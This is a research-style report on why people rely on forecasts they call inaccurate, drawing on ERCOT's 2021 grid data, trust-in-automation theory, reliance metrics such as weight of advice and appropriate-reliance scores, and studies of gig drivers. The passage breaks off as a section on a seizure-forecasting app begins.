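# Why people rely on forecasting tools they call inaccurate, and when they can correct that reliance

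## What does it mean to depend on a forecast one calls inaccurate?

Some people act every day on forecasts they consider poor. A grid controller schedules power plants from a demand forecast, a planner orders stock from a sales forecast, and a driver picks a road from a predicted arrival time. Any of them may say the prediction is usually inaccurate. In this report, an operator is anyone who has to act on a forecast, at work or in daily life. A forecasting tool is any system that gives operators a prediction or a recommendation based on one, from a simple statistical model to an AI assistant. How operators use such tools is a question for human factors (the study of how people work with machines), forecasting research and the psychology of advice.

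One such case came up in Texas on 17 June 2021. Woody Rickerson, a vice president of the grid operator ERCOT, was answering questions from the state's Public Utility Commission, three days after a run of power-plant breakdowns had led ERCOT to ask Texans to use less electricity. ERCOT keeps a seven-day outlook of how much gas and coal generation will be available, which it assembles from the generators' own reports. According to KCEN, a Texas television station, Rickerson said the data was "not very good more than 18 to 24 hours out" and that ERCOT could not really rely on it. ERCOT still had to study conditions two days ahead, and for those studies, he said, "we have to make assumptions on what that thermal generation is going to do." (KCEN dates the hearing to 22 June but also calls it a Thursday meeting. Mark Watson (2021), reporting for S&P Global, and CBS News' *Public Utility Commission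 Grills ERCOT* both put it on Thursday the 17th.)

ERCOT's own figures roughly support him. In its operations report for July, ERCOT (2021) compared the capacity in generators' plans with the actual capacity. Until noon the day before, the plans were off by an average of at least 15,700 MW, more than a fifth of that month's peak demand. The average error fell to 1,713 MW by 2 p.m. and to 481 MW after the generators' last changes. These averages do not separate gas and coal from other plants, so they are only a loose test of what Rickerson said.

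This answer from one official at one hearing illustrates the pattern but doesn't show how common it is. It is also a mixed case, because ERCOT's staff used their own assumptions in place of the forecast beyond a day ahead, but Watson reported that the generators' plans were still one of the inputs ERCOT used to decide whether enough plants would be running the next day.

### Trust and reliance

Whether Rickerson trusted the outlook is a separate question from whether ERCOT relied on it. Most later research follows the distinction Lee and See drew in *Trust in automation* (2004). Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help one reach a goal under uncertainty, while reliance is a behaviour. Reliance on a forecast is the degree to which the operator's decision follows it.

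Lee and See use a chain from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Perceived accuracy, meaning how accurate the operator says or believes the tool is, belongs at the start of this chain, and reliance belongs at the end. An operator can therefore call a tool inaccurate and still rely on it, because attitudes, intentions and circumstances also affect what they do.

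A person can doubt a tool's accuracy and still trust it. A track record is only one of the grounds for trust that Lee and See list. The others are an understanding of how the tool works and a sense that it is doing the job its designers built it for. An engineer might think little of a model's record and still trust it because she knows how it works and where it fails. People also don't always act as they intend. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system and mean to use it but lack the time to switch it on. An operator may also lack the time to do without a tool she would rather not use, and this case is at least as relevant to forecasts.

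Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or underuse "disuse". Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in after the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of disuse is that some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Reliance is appropriate when the operator follows the tool where that improves the decision and departs from it where it does not.

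Lee and See offer three measures of how well a person's trust fits a tool. Calibration is the match between the person's trust and what the tool can do. A dispatcher who expects a wind forecast to be within 500 MW of actual output, when it is usually within 1,500, overtrusts it. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. If a stock planner regards all ten of her product forecasts as so-so when some are excellent and some useless, her trust may be right on average, but its resolution is poor. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular part of the tool or a particular moment. A driver who trusts a navigation app's route but not its arrival time shows functional specificity. If he does trust the arrival time on a quiet Sunday morning, he shows temporal specificity too.

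By this standard, Rickerson's remark was rather good, because he doubted one component of ERCOT's forecasts over one range of lead times. Recording only that he "called the forecast inaccurate" leaves out most of what he knew.

### What "inaccurate" can mean

An operator's complaint that a forecast is inaccurate is very little help in deciding how to use it, because forecasts can be wrong in different ways, some of which are easy to tolerate.

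The generators' noon plans understated the grid's actual capacity in every hour of July 2021, by between 5,112 MW and 25,814 MW. An operator who knows about a steady bias like this can partly correct it. Adding back the average shortfall would have brought the plans much closer to the actual capacity, though they would still have been off by some 10,000 MW in the most extreme hours.

A fixed correction cannot remove noise, meaning errors that run in both directions. After the generators' last changes, the remaining errors were of this kind, ranging from 2,884 MW too little to 1,397 MW too much. Slack helps with such errors, and ERCOT's *Summer 2021 Operational and Market Review* (2021) gives forecast errors, along with unplanned plant outages, as the reason for running the grid more conservatively and buying more reserves. ERCOT's *Forecast Variability Report* (2026) now also tells users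 how much slack a given day may need. Each weekday, it grades how far demand, wind and solar output may depart from the forecasts for two days ahead. A "high" grade for demand means demand could exceed the forecast by more than 3,000 MW.

Tools that give probabilities can be badly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities don't match observed frequencies. Calibration in this sense has nothing to do with users' trust. Suppose it rains on only 40% of the days for which a tool gives a 70% chance. An operator who has kept a record can read 70% as 40%. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) states the general principle that a forecast's accuracy depends on avoiding systematic mistakes and containing a lot of information. A user who knows about the systematic mistakes can reverse them, but can't recover information that the forecast never contained. For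 example, a yes-or-no rain forecast that was wrong every day would be as useful as a perfect one to a user who noticed the pattern.

More than other complaints, a complaint about false alarms depends on what the operator stands to lose. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a panel of weather scientists, gives the example of an invented year of daily rain forecasts. The tool predicts rain on 120 days, is right on 82 of them, and misses rain on 23 others. It is correct on 83% of days (predicting "dry" every day would have scored 71%), yet almost a third of its rain warnings are false. That is tolerable for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The panel notes that deliberately overforecasting fog at an airport may be justified, even if it produces many false alarms, because the consequences of a miss are so serious. The danger is that people start to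 ignore such a tool, and Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse.

A tool can also do well over the year but badly in the hours that matter most, and averages easily hide this. The Joint Working Group warns that pooling all cases can tilt a score towards the most common conditions, such as days without severe weather. ERCOT guards against this in its monthly overview for June (ERCOT, 2021) by scoring its hour-ahead wind forecasts separately for hours when wind power drops steeply and for other high-risk hours. The commission's chairman, Peter Lake, had the same worry at the June hearing. "Every morning, we're skydiving," he said, and after one failure the averages no longer matter. An operator can rely on such a tool on ordinary days and keep a bigger margin on dangerous ones, provided that she can tell in advance which days are dangerous.

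All this weakens the link between how closely a forecast matches the weather and how much it helps its users. Murphy (1993), in *What Is a Good Forecast?*, called the first quality and the second value, and warned that when quality is treated as a single dimension, value need not rise steadily with it. The Joint Working Group gives the example of a model that predicts scattered thunderstorms in the right region but in the wrong spots. The model does badly on most standard scores, but a forecaster writing the public bulletin may still find it very useful.

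### The decision horizon

How much an operator can do about any of these faults depends on the decision horizon, the time between a decision and the event it prepares for.

Forecast error usually grows with lead time, since more can change in between. The ERCOT figures fit that pattern, but the error falls abruptly, by nine-tenths in two hours. That drop probably has less to do with the difficulty of prediction than with when generators fill in their plans. Rickerson told the commission that the data was originally supposed to be good for seven days, and that ERCOT's systems were set up to receive better data.

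A short horizon also rules out waiting for a better forecast. Someone studying the day after tomorrow has to enter a figure today, and the realistic alternative to a poor forecast is often a guess. By contrast, ERCOT has years to revise its long-range demand forecast. According to the environmental group Sierra Club's *Texas Transmission Series Part 1* (2026), ERCOT did not trust its own figure of 367 GW of demand by 2032, largely because nobody knows how many of the planned data centres will be built.

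In exchange, the operator knows by the weekend what happened on Thursday and can score both the tool's forecast and her own judgement, if somebody has written them down. This outcome feedback is the main reason to hope that people can correct their reliance on short-range forecasts, but it is sometimes hard to interpret. For 14 June 2021, ERCOT had forecast demand above 73 GW, and the peak was 69.9 GW. ERCOT had also asked the public to conserve electricity that day, so the gap reflects both forecast error and any effect of the appeal.

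### Three readings of the same behaviour

When an operator calls a tool inaccurate but keeps using it, the simplest explanation is that she is using it sensibly. She knows its faults, discounts it where it is weak, keeps a margin for error, and does better with it than without it. Much of the ERCOT case fits this explanation. Rickerson put the forecast's useful limit at about a day ahead, his staff made assumptions beyond that, and he told the commission that ERCOT was keeping more reserves online. If this explanation holds generally, decisions should be better with the tool than without it, and operators should rely on it less where it is less accurate.

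She may instead intend to give the forecast little weight but move her estimate towards it more than she means to. This can look exactly like sensible use to an observer, and may feel that way to her. To tell the two apart, we need to know what she would have decided without seeing the forecast, or how much weight she meant to give it.

A person may also depend on a forecast she calls inaccurate because she has little choice. A rule or a manager may require the tool, or there may be nothing else to go on. Her opinion of the tool could then change completely without changing her behaviour. The standard vocabulary fits this case badly, because Parasuraman and Riley define "use" as voluntary. Their closest term is "abuse", which means designers or managers automating a task without due regard for the effect on human performance. ERCOT's reliance also partly fits this case, since Rickerson named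 no other source for what the plants would do in the reported exchange.

One person can fit all of these descriptions in a single week, and the remedies have little in common. A warning to trust the tool less might help operators who are swayed by its forecasts despite doubting them, but it would harm those who already use the tool well and do nothing for those whose managers require them to use it.

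### When the complaint is wrong

All of these interpretations assume that the operator is right to call the tool inaccurate, but the operator may be mistaken, since few people record how often forecasts turn out to be right. The Joint Working Group considers comparing forecasts and outcomes by eye one of the best ways to check a forecast, but also very prone to subjective bias. In its invented example of a year of rain forecasts, someone who remembers the 38 false warnings will call the tool poor, while someone who counts all 365 days of the same record will not.

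Specialists with full data have this problem too. Several studies had found that AI weather models, despite good average scores, did worse than physics-based models on record-breaking extremes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, tested AI models that give probabilities and found them clearly better on extreme heat, including records, than the leading European physics-based ensemble. They attribute much of the earlier finding to comparisons between single-value forecasts of different quantities. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) is more cautious about which kind of model is better. It found that the physics-based model predicts records far more often, so it tends to score better when only days with an extreme are counted, while the AI models tend to score better when false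 alarms are considered worse than misses. The models' forecasts contained similar amounts of information, and most of the difference in rank came from miscalibration.

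## How are trust, reliance and calibration measured?

Researchers can rarely tell from a decision alone whether an operator is using a poor forecast wisely. How much more they need to know depends on the measure. For a trust questionnaire, they need only someone willing to answer it. To calculate weight of advice, they need the estimate the person made before seeing the forecast. To separate good reliance from bad, they also need the outcome, and for the most demanding measure they need a model of how well anyone could have done with the same information.

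### Trust questionnaires

The most widely used questionnaire on trust in automated systems comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), a report for the US Air Force whose journal version appeared in 2000. Earlier questionnaires were based on theories of trust, but Jian and colleagues wanted to start from what people mean by the word. With help from seven graduate students of linguistics or English, they listed 96 words related to trust or distrust. Another 120 people rated how closely each word was related to one or the other. Thirty more people then took 30 of the most relevant words and rated how similar the words in each of the 435 possible pairs were. The researchers grouped the words that people judged similar and used the groups to write 12 items. For example, "deception", "lie", "phony" and a few similar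 words became "The system is deceptive", and "mistrust", "suspicion" and "distrust" became "I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or output". Respondents answer on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely), and researchers usually average the answers after reversing the negative items.

Averaging makes sense if distrust is the opposite of trust. Jian and colleagues concluded that it was, because people's ratings of how the words related to trust and to distrust had a correlation of about −0.95. But those ratings were about the meanings of words, and a dispatcher who agrees that suspicion is the opposite of confidence may still be confident in tomorrow's forecast and suspicious of next week's. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, reanalysed the answers of 129 students in four flight-simulator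 experiments and found that trust and distrust were separate factors. They also found that this scale was only weakly related to one based on Lee and See's three grounds for trust, so studies that use different "trust" questionnaires may be measuring somewhat different things. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’*, found that the original scale is skewed towards positive ratings. An average of 5 is therefore weak evidence that a workforce trusts its tool, although a fall from 5 to 4 after a bad month may still reflect a real loss of trust.

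*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) provides the best evidence for the scale. In two studies with 270 people each, participants read about an AI system, such as a self-driving car or an assistant that recommends phone plans. The system performed well or badly in the first study, and acted with more or less integrity in the second. For every system, trust scores were higher when it performed well or acted with more integrity, and models that included the scores explained more than 70% of the variation in people's stated intentions to use it. The researchers then cut the scale to three items, which ask how far the respondent has confidence in the assistant, finds it reliable and can trust it. This version is short enough to repeat during a shift. But participants never had to act on a recommendation, so the results connect trust with intentions and not with reliance. The link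 to behaviour can be much weaker. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a different trust questionnaire had a correlation of only 0.43 with following an AI's advice.

Averaging the items hides differences between a person's answers, which matter when studying people who use forecasts they call inaccurate. A grid official who thinks the generators' reports are honest but of poor quality might give 2 to "The system is reliable" and 6 to "The system has integrity". His average on those two items would be the same as that of a colleague who gave 4 to both. Anyone studying this behaviour should examine the items separately, and preferably ask about accuracy in its own question.

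To test how well calibrated a person's trust is, a researcher has to ask a separate question whose answer can be checked against the forecast's record, such as "On how many of the next 20 days will the forecast be within 500 MW?" If a dispatcher answers 8 and the forecast is that accurate on 15, she underestimates it. Her answer measures perceived accuracy, which is narrower than trust. A trust score of 5 out of 7 can't be called too high, because it has no unit in common with an error of 1,500 MW. Scores are more useful for measuring what Lee and See call resolution, such as whether a planner who rates ten product forecasts gives the better ones higher ratings.

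### Weight of advice

The usual way to measure reliance on a numerical forecast is to see how far people move. A stock planner expects to sell 100 units. The tool then predicts 140, and she settles on 120. She has covered 20 of the 40 units between her first estimate and the advice, so her weight of advice is 0.5:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Önkal, Gönül and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating expert advice in forecasting*, set this measure beside two close relatives. "Advice shift" is the same ratio without the absolute values, so it can be negative. "Weight of own estimate" divides the distance between the advice and the final estimate by the distance between the advice and the first estimate. All three work well as long as the final estimate lies between the other two numbers, and they come apart when it doesn't:

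| Final estimate (first estimate 100, advice 140) | Advice shift | Weight of advice | Weight of own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 120 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 140 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 90 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 150 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

If a planner first estimates 100, is advised 140 and reacts by going down to 90, her weight of advice is 0.25, the same as if she had moved up to 110. The sign of the advice shift distinguishes the two cases. If she instead goes past the advice to 150, the weight on her own estimate is 0.25, which looks ordinary, but the weight of advice is 1.25, which looks impossible. Adding the two weights is a simple check, because they sum to 1 only when the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the advice, and they sum to 1.5 for both 90 and 150.

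If the first estimate and the advice are the same, all three ratios have a zero denominator and are undefined. If they are close, a small revision can produce a large ratio. A planner who starts at 138, sees 140 and finishes at 142 has hardly changed her mind, but her weight of advice is 2. Researchers have to drop or cap such cases, and the dropped cases are unlikely to be a random sample, since people and tools probably agree most often when the forecast is easy. Agreement can also change a decision without changing the estimate. A planner who already expected 140 may feel surer when the tool also forecasts 140, and order less safety stock. Önkal and colleagues could detect some of this effect because they asked for a 90% prediction interval with each forecast and measured how much its width changed.

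Their first experiment also shows how much the result can depend on the choice of measure. They asked 107 business students in Ankara to forecast share prices with advice from a source. Some students first saw 12 of the source's earlier forecasts with an average error of about 3%, others saw 12 with an average error of about 15%, and a control group saw none. Everyone then forecast 12 new prices, received identical advice and could revise their forecasts. Students changed 81% of their forecasts after seeing the good record, 80% after seeing the bad one and 58% in the control group. The average size of the change was 4.4% after the good record, 2.9% after the bad one and 2.8% in the control group. Students who had seen the bad record therefore revised about as often as those who had seen the good one, but by about as much as the control group.

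The average weight can also be 0.5 when nobody compromised, for example if five planners adopt the tool's 140 and five stay at 100. And a weight alone doesn't show whether the reliance was wise, since even a poor forecast can deserve some weight. But it can show whether people rely on the tool as much as they intend to. If a planner says beforehand that she will give the tool a quarter of the weight, and then regularly moves halfway to its forecast, the tool is influencing her more than she intends.

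### Separating good reliance from bad

Many tools give a category instead of a number, and then researchers can count cases. Suppose an operator has to say on each of 100 days whether demand will exceed a certain limit. She gives her own answer, sees the tool's yes or no, and gives a final answer:

| Her first answer | The tool's answer | Days | What she does | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
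| Right | Right | 40 | Keeps the shared answer | 40 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps the shared answer | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | Switches on 18 days | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | Keeps her own answer on 8 days | 8 |

She ends up right on 66 days. Alone she would have been right on 60, and the tool was right on 70.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for the two simplest measures. The agreement fraction is the share of all final answers that match the tool's, here 80%. It can overstate reliance, because on 50 of those 80 days she had reached the same answer by herself. The switch fraction is the share of disagreements in which she changed to the tool's answer, here 30 out of 50, or 60%. Neither fraction depends on who was right.

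Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, split the disagreements by who was right and calculated two scores:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that the person corrected by switching ÷ all cases where the person was wrong at first and the tool was right

relative self-reliance = right first answers that the person kept ÷ all cases where the person was right at first and the tool was wrong

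The operator scores 18/30 = 0.6 on relative AI reliance and 8/20 = 0.4 on relative self-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the days of agreement because those days don't show whether she relied on the tool or on herself. They require a first answer for a related, partly ethical reason. Leading someone to abandon a correct answer is different from failing to correct a wrong one, but the final answer is the same in both cases.

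It is easy to get a perfect score on either measure alone. Someone who always follows the tool scores 1 for AI reliance and 0 for self-reliance, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse. Someone who decides by tossing a coin scores about 0.5 on both. The two scores add up to 1 whenever a person switches equally often whether the tool is right or wrong. The operator's scores do too, because she switched on 60% of the days when the tool was right and 60% of the days when it was wrong. She therefore showed no ability to tell good advice from bad. She still gained six correct answers from the tool, but only because it was right in more of their disagreements than she was.

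Schemmer and colleagues' own results look less encouraging when read this way. They asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with help from an AI. They picked the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half of them. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict scored 0.30 on AI reliance and 0.72 on self-reliance, which means they accepted correct advice only about 30% of the time and wrong advice about 28% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues took the 0.72 as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice to a high degree, but participants were mostly just reluctant to switch. In the group that also saw which words had influenced the AI, the scores were 0.39 and 0.69, so the gap between accepting correct advice (39%) and wrong advice (31%) was somewhat larger. The rise in AI reliance was on the edge of statistical significance.

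An overall score for appropriate reliance can rise even if people get no better at telling right advice from wrong. If a tool is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise the score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations showed no sign of affecting responses to right and wrong advice differently, and the paper warns against concluding that they helped participants tell the two apart.

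Perfect scores on both of Schemmer and colleagues' measures are usually out of reach. If a tool's errors are random, the user can't predict them. The best she can do is always follow whichever is right more often, herself or the tool, and one of her two scores will then be 0. She shouldn't be blamed for that score, so the measurement has to account for what she could have known.

### Comparing people with an ideal user

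*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures reliance against how well a perfectly rational person would have done with the same information. The framework was partly a response to a contradiction in earlier research, which the operator's 100 days can illustrate. She did worse than the tool, which suggests that she should have followed it more. But on 12 days she gave up a correct answer for a wrong one, which suggests that she should have followed it less.

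Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which she follows the tool. The operator followed the tool in 30 of 50 disagreements, a reliance level of 0.6.

The baseline is the best result possible for someone who knows how accurate the tool and the operator are overall but doesn't look at individual days. That person would always go with the more accurate of the two, which here is the tool, so the baseline is 70 correct answers.

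Suppose the operator can see each day whether the weather is settled. Of the 50 disagreements, 35 fell on settled days, when the tool was right 28 times, and 15 fell on unsettled days, when it was right only twice. An ideal user would follow the tool on settled days and her own judgement on unsettled ones. She would be right on 28 + 13 days of disagreement and on the 40 days when both were right, which gives a benchmark of 81 days. This exceeds the baseline by 11, the most that anyone could gain from combining the two sources day by day.

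The ideal user follows the tool in 35 of the 50 disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level is 0.7. At 0.6, the operator relies on the tool slightly too little.

To estimate how many correct answers the operator loses this way, Guo and colleagues imagine an ideal user who follows the tool as often as the operator did but chooses the days. This user would follow it on 30 of the 35 settled days and could expect it to be right on 24 of them. Her own answer would be right on about one of the other 5 settled days and on 13 of the unsettled days. Adding the 40 shared correct answers gives her a total of 78.

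The operator's shortfall of 15 correct answers has two parts. She loses 3 (81 − 78) by relying on the tool at the wrong rate, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. She loses the other 12 (78 − 66) by following it on the wrong days, which they call discrimination loss. To compare experiments, they divide each loss by the possible gain, which is 11 here. The results are 0.27 and 1.09, which add up to more than 1 because she did worse than the baseline.

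The distinction matters for training, because this operator could gain more from learning when to follow the tool than from changing how often she follows it. If a trainer persuaded her to follow it in 70% of disagreements, but she still chose the days no better than chance, she could expect to be right on 67 days instead of 66. If she kept her present rate but learned to use the weather to choose the days, she could be right on 78.

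The same method works with any scoring rule, so researchers can penalize a missed peak in demand more than a false alarm. It also shows when the level of reliance hardly matters. If the tool and the person are equally uninformative, following either one gives the same poor result, so it makes no sense to call any rate of reliance too high.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the AI's explanations brought no further improvement because they made people rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues agreed that people followed the AI more often than an ideal user would, but found that this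 reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from accepting its answer on the wrong questions. In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than people at spotting fake hotel reviews that the benchmark was barely above the baseline. Participants had almost nothing to gain from using their own judgement, so the experiment was a poor test of how well they could combine it with the AI's.

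The benchmark is the weak point. It was easy to calculate here because the operator's information distinguished only two kinds of day. In the hotel experiment every review was a different text, and if an analyst assumes that each text always goes with its recorded result, the "ideal" user knows every answer. Guo and colleagues treat this figure as an upper limit. For a lower limit, they group similar cases, find the best rule for each group and test it on held-out data. Their main results use the upper limit, and they report that the conclusions also held with the grouped data. Even a well-estimated benchmark is a demanding standard for real people, because the ideal user already knows that the tool fails in unsettled weather, while an operator has to learn that from experience. Some of her discrimination loss may therefore reflect inexperience.

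### What researchers use in practice

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed experiments since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance on AI advice through people's behaviour. Of 729 search results, 22 studies qualified. Ten took the "traditional" view, in which following wrong advice is overreliance and rejecting right advice is underreliance, whatever the person thought at first. Ten used the two scores from Schemmer and colleagues. The other two took a "dominance" view, which measures whether the technology moved the final decision in a good or a bad direction. This approach uses odds ratios instead of proportions, according to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024).

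The same event has a different name under each of the three views, so a reader who compares rates of "overreliance" across papers has to check how each paper defines it. When a person is wrong at first and then takes correct advice, this is "appropriate reliance" under the traditional view, "correct AI reliance" under the second and "beneficial over-reliance" under the third. The traditional rates of overreliance also include days when the person and the tool independently made the same mistake. Under that view, the operator with the 100 days overrelied on 22 of the 30 days when the tool was wrong, although it changed her mind on only 12 of them.

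The studies themselves are some way from the situations of grid controllers and stock planners. Twenty of the 22 recruited novices, and seven used a simulated AI. Only one had people estimate a value, while the others dealt with choices between categories. Raees and Papangelis also note that few studies follow reliance over time, which is a serious gap for anyone interested in people who use the same forecast every morning. On the other hand, 20 of the studies recorded a first answer before showing the advice, which is where workplaces usually fall short. (The review left out studies that measured only agreement or switching, so it doesn't show how common those cruder measures are.)

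### Measuring reliance at work

Researchers can use a trust questionnaire directly in a control room, as long as its items name one forecast and one range of lead times. The main difficulty is that employees may not want to say what they think of a tool their manager chose, but if they answer anonymously, nobody can match their answers to their decisions. Identifying employees by code numbers that only an outside researcher can link to names would solve most of this problem.

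Measures of reliance are harder to transfer to company records. These may contain the tool's forecast, the planner's final figure and the actual sales, but not what she would have forecast without the tool. An analyst therefore can't calculate a weight of advice. If the tool predicted 140 and the planner ordered 140, she may have deferred to it or reached the same figure herself. The analyst can check whether her overrides, meaning her changes to the forecast, brought it closer to actual sales. But he can't check whether the tool made her more accurate than she would have been alone, which is what one needs to know about a forecast that people call inaccurate.

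The most direct remedy is to ask planners for a first estimate on a random sample of days, before they see the forecast. Asking for it may change the behaviour under study, since a planner who has just written down 100 may feel committed to that number. There is a little evidence on this. In the third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some had to answer before seeing an AI's recommendation and others saw it immediately, and the two groups' accuracy did not clearly differ. That result is reassuring about the quality of the decisions, but the groups could still have relied on the AI to different degrees.

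Another remedy is to withhold the forecast at random in some cases and compare average decisions with and without it. Suppose the tool predicts 140 units for each of a set of similar products, and planners order 112 on average without the forecast and 124 with it. The forecast has moved their orders by 12 of a possible 28 units, a group weight of about 0.43. This method needs no first estimates, but it gives no individual scores. Where withholding a forecast would be dangerous, as it might be on a power grid, a colleague who hasn't seen it could make a separate estimate. The operator's decision would then be compared with the colleague's judgement instead of the operator's own.

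Calculating relative AI reliance and self-reliance requires the person's first answer in each case, so group averages are not enough. It also requires outcomes that the decision didn't alter, which excludes days like the one when ERCOT appealed for conservation. For numerical forecasts, the analyst has to define "right", and could count whichever of the two estimates was closer to the outcome. Both measures also need many cases where the first answer and the tool's forecast disagree. In the 100-day example, self-reliance is calculated from 20 cases, so one different decision would change it by five percentage points.

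Comparing the operator with an ideal user requires all of this, plus an estimate of the harm each kind of error does and a record of what she could see when she decided. Few employers are likely to keep such a record unless they plan for it. It has to include the weather report, the version of the forecast on her screen and any warnings that came with it. These have to be saved at the time, because if she reconstructs them a month later, knowing how the day turned out may affect what she remembers.

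## Do people keep using forecasts they call inaccurate when they are free to ignore them?

People who choose their own tools are the best test of whether doubters keep using a forecast, because no rule or manager requires them to. Researchers have studied several such groups, including delivery drivers and farmers, and in most of them some people keep using forecasts they doubt, though it is harder to say how many.

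These studies rarely used computer records of what people opened or did. Researchers mostly asked people about their habits, which people may misremember or describe too favorably. Studies of current users also miss everyone who found the tool useless and left, so they can overstate how attached doubters are to it.

### Gig drivers with an earnings forecast

In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) built a tool for people who drive for platforms such as Uber and DoorDash and must decide when to work without knowing what they will earn. A driver entered the hours she was free and either the most hours she wanted to work or the least money she wanted to make. The tool highlighted the best hours and estimated her earnings in each. Each estimate was a simple average of what drivers on the same platforms in her city had earned at that hour of that weekday in August 2023.

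In September 2023 the researchers recruited 51 drivers in Los Angeles, New York, Chicago and Houston who used Gridwise, an app for gig drivers; 33 finished the study. On the first day, drivers answered a survey about their habits and goals, then saw a schedule and answered another about how much they trusted the tool. They used the tool on seven days within a two-week period, receiving each day's schedule by email half an hour before their free hours began. After those hours, they answered a short survey about how their earnings compared with the estimate and whether they meant to rely on the tool more, less or about the same the next day, or take a day's break from it. After the seventh day, a final survey asked them to look back on their trust in the tool. Drivers didn't have to follow the schedule to get paid, but half of the $40 reward was a bonus for finishing all the surveys.

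Drivers said their earnings roughly matched the estimate after 49% of these daily uses, beat it after 23% and fell short after 28%. Chen and colleagues then modelled whether drivers kept up or raised their intended reliance for the next day, controlling for their trust score. The model's value was 0.625 when the estimate had seemed accurate and 0.411 when it hadn't, a difference that is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.003). Perceived accuracy mattered, but the value was still about two-thirds as high when the estimate had seemed inaccurate.

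The 0.411 is probably too low for a real driver, because it applies to someone with a trust score of zero on a scale that starts at 1. For a driver with a middling trust score of 3, the same model gives about 0.50 after a bad day and 0.71 after a good one. A logistic version of the model, which suits a yes-or-no outcome better, gives 0.52 and 0.84. So such a driver still planned to rely on the tool at least as much about half the time when it had just forecast more than she made.

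Chen and colleagues counted an estimate as accurate whenever the driver felt she had earned at least that much. A driver who made $200 on a day when the tool predicted $100 would therefore be in the "accurate" group, although the forecast was badly wrong. Because the study compares days that disappointed drivers with days that didn't, it doesn't show that half of the drivers who called the forecast inaccurate kept relying on it.

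The measure of reliance can also misclassify drivers. A driver who ignored the schedule on Tuesday and planned to ignore it again on Wednesday would answer "about the same", and so count as keeping up her reliance. A driver who missed the next day's survey counted as having cut back, even if she was only busy. Apart from these missed surveys, which were logged, the measure is based entirely on what drivers said they intended to do.

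The researchers also divided the drivers among four versions of the screen, and these results come closer to showing whether people keep using forecasts they call inaccurate. The low and high figures in the last two versions were the 10th and 90th percentiles of past earnings. The scores are model estimates, useful for comparing the rows with one another.

| What the driver saw | Daily trust (1 to 5) | Reliance kept up or raised |
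|---|---|---|
| Average earnings for the week and for each hour | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| Average earnings for each day and each hour | 3.08 | 0.60 |
| Average, low and high earnings for the week and each hour | 3.52 | 0.50 |
| The same ranges, worded as what "a driver" earns on average | 2.77 | 0.59 |

Drivers who saw the hedged wording trusted the tool least, yet their reliance score was nearly twice that of drivers who saw the plainest screen. Chen and colleagues suggest that finer detail or hedging gave people realistic expectations, which kept them interested even when they had little trust. The difference may instead come from dropout, which lowers the reliance score and was less common in those two groups. Distrustful drivers in the other groups may also have quit before they could report low trust, which would make those groups look more trusting than they were at the start. Each screen started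 with only about 13 drivers, so a repeat of the study could easily rank the screens differently.

The researchers' interviews with seven drivers help show what relying on a doubtful estimate can involve. One driver ignored the schedule during hours when he thought the tool was underestimating his earnings, but used it as a reference at other times. Three treated the estimates as targets, which can motivate people without being accurate. Three had seen hourly estimates that were too low, or wrong in both directions, but still thought the daily totals were about right. This makes sense because hourly errors partly cancel over a day. A fourth driver lost trust when the estimates didn't match his expectations, and mostly kept to his own routine.

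### People with epilepsy and a seizure forecast

A gig driver who follows a bad forecast loses an evening's pay. Stirling, Nurse and colleagues (2024), in *User experience of a seizure risk forecasting app*, studied people with more to lose. The app, made by the company Seer Medical, looks for recurring cycles in the timing of a person's past seizures and in linked body data. From these it forecasts the risk of a seizure for each hour and day, up to 60 days ahead. (Some of the researchers worked for Seer Medical.)

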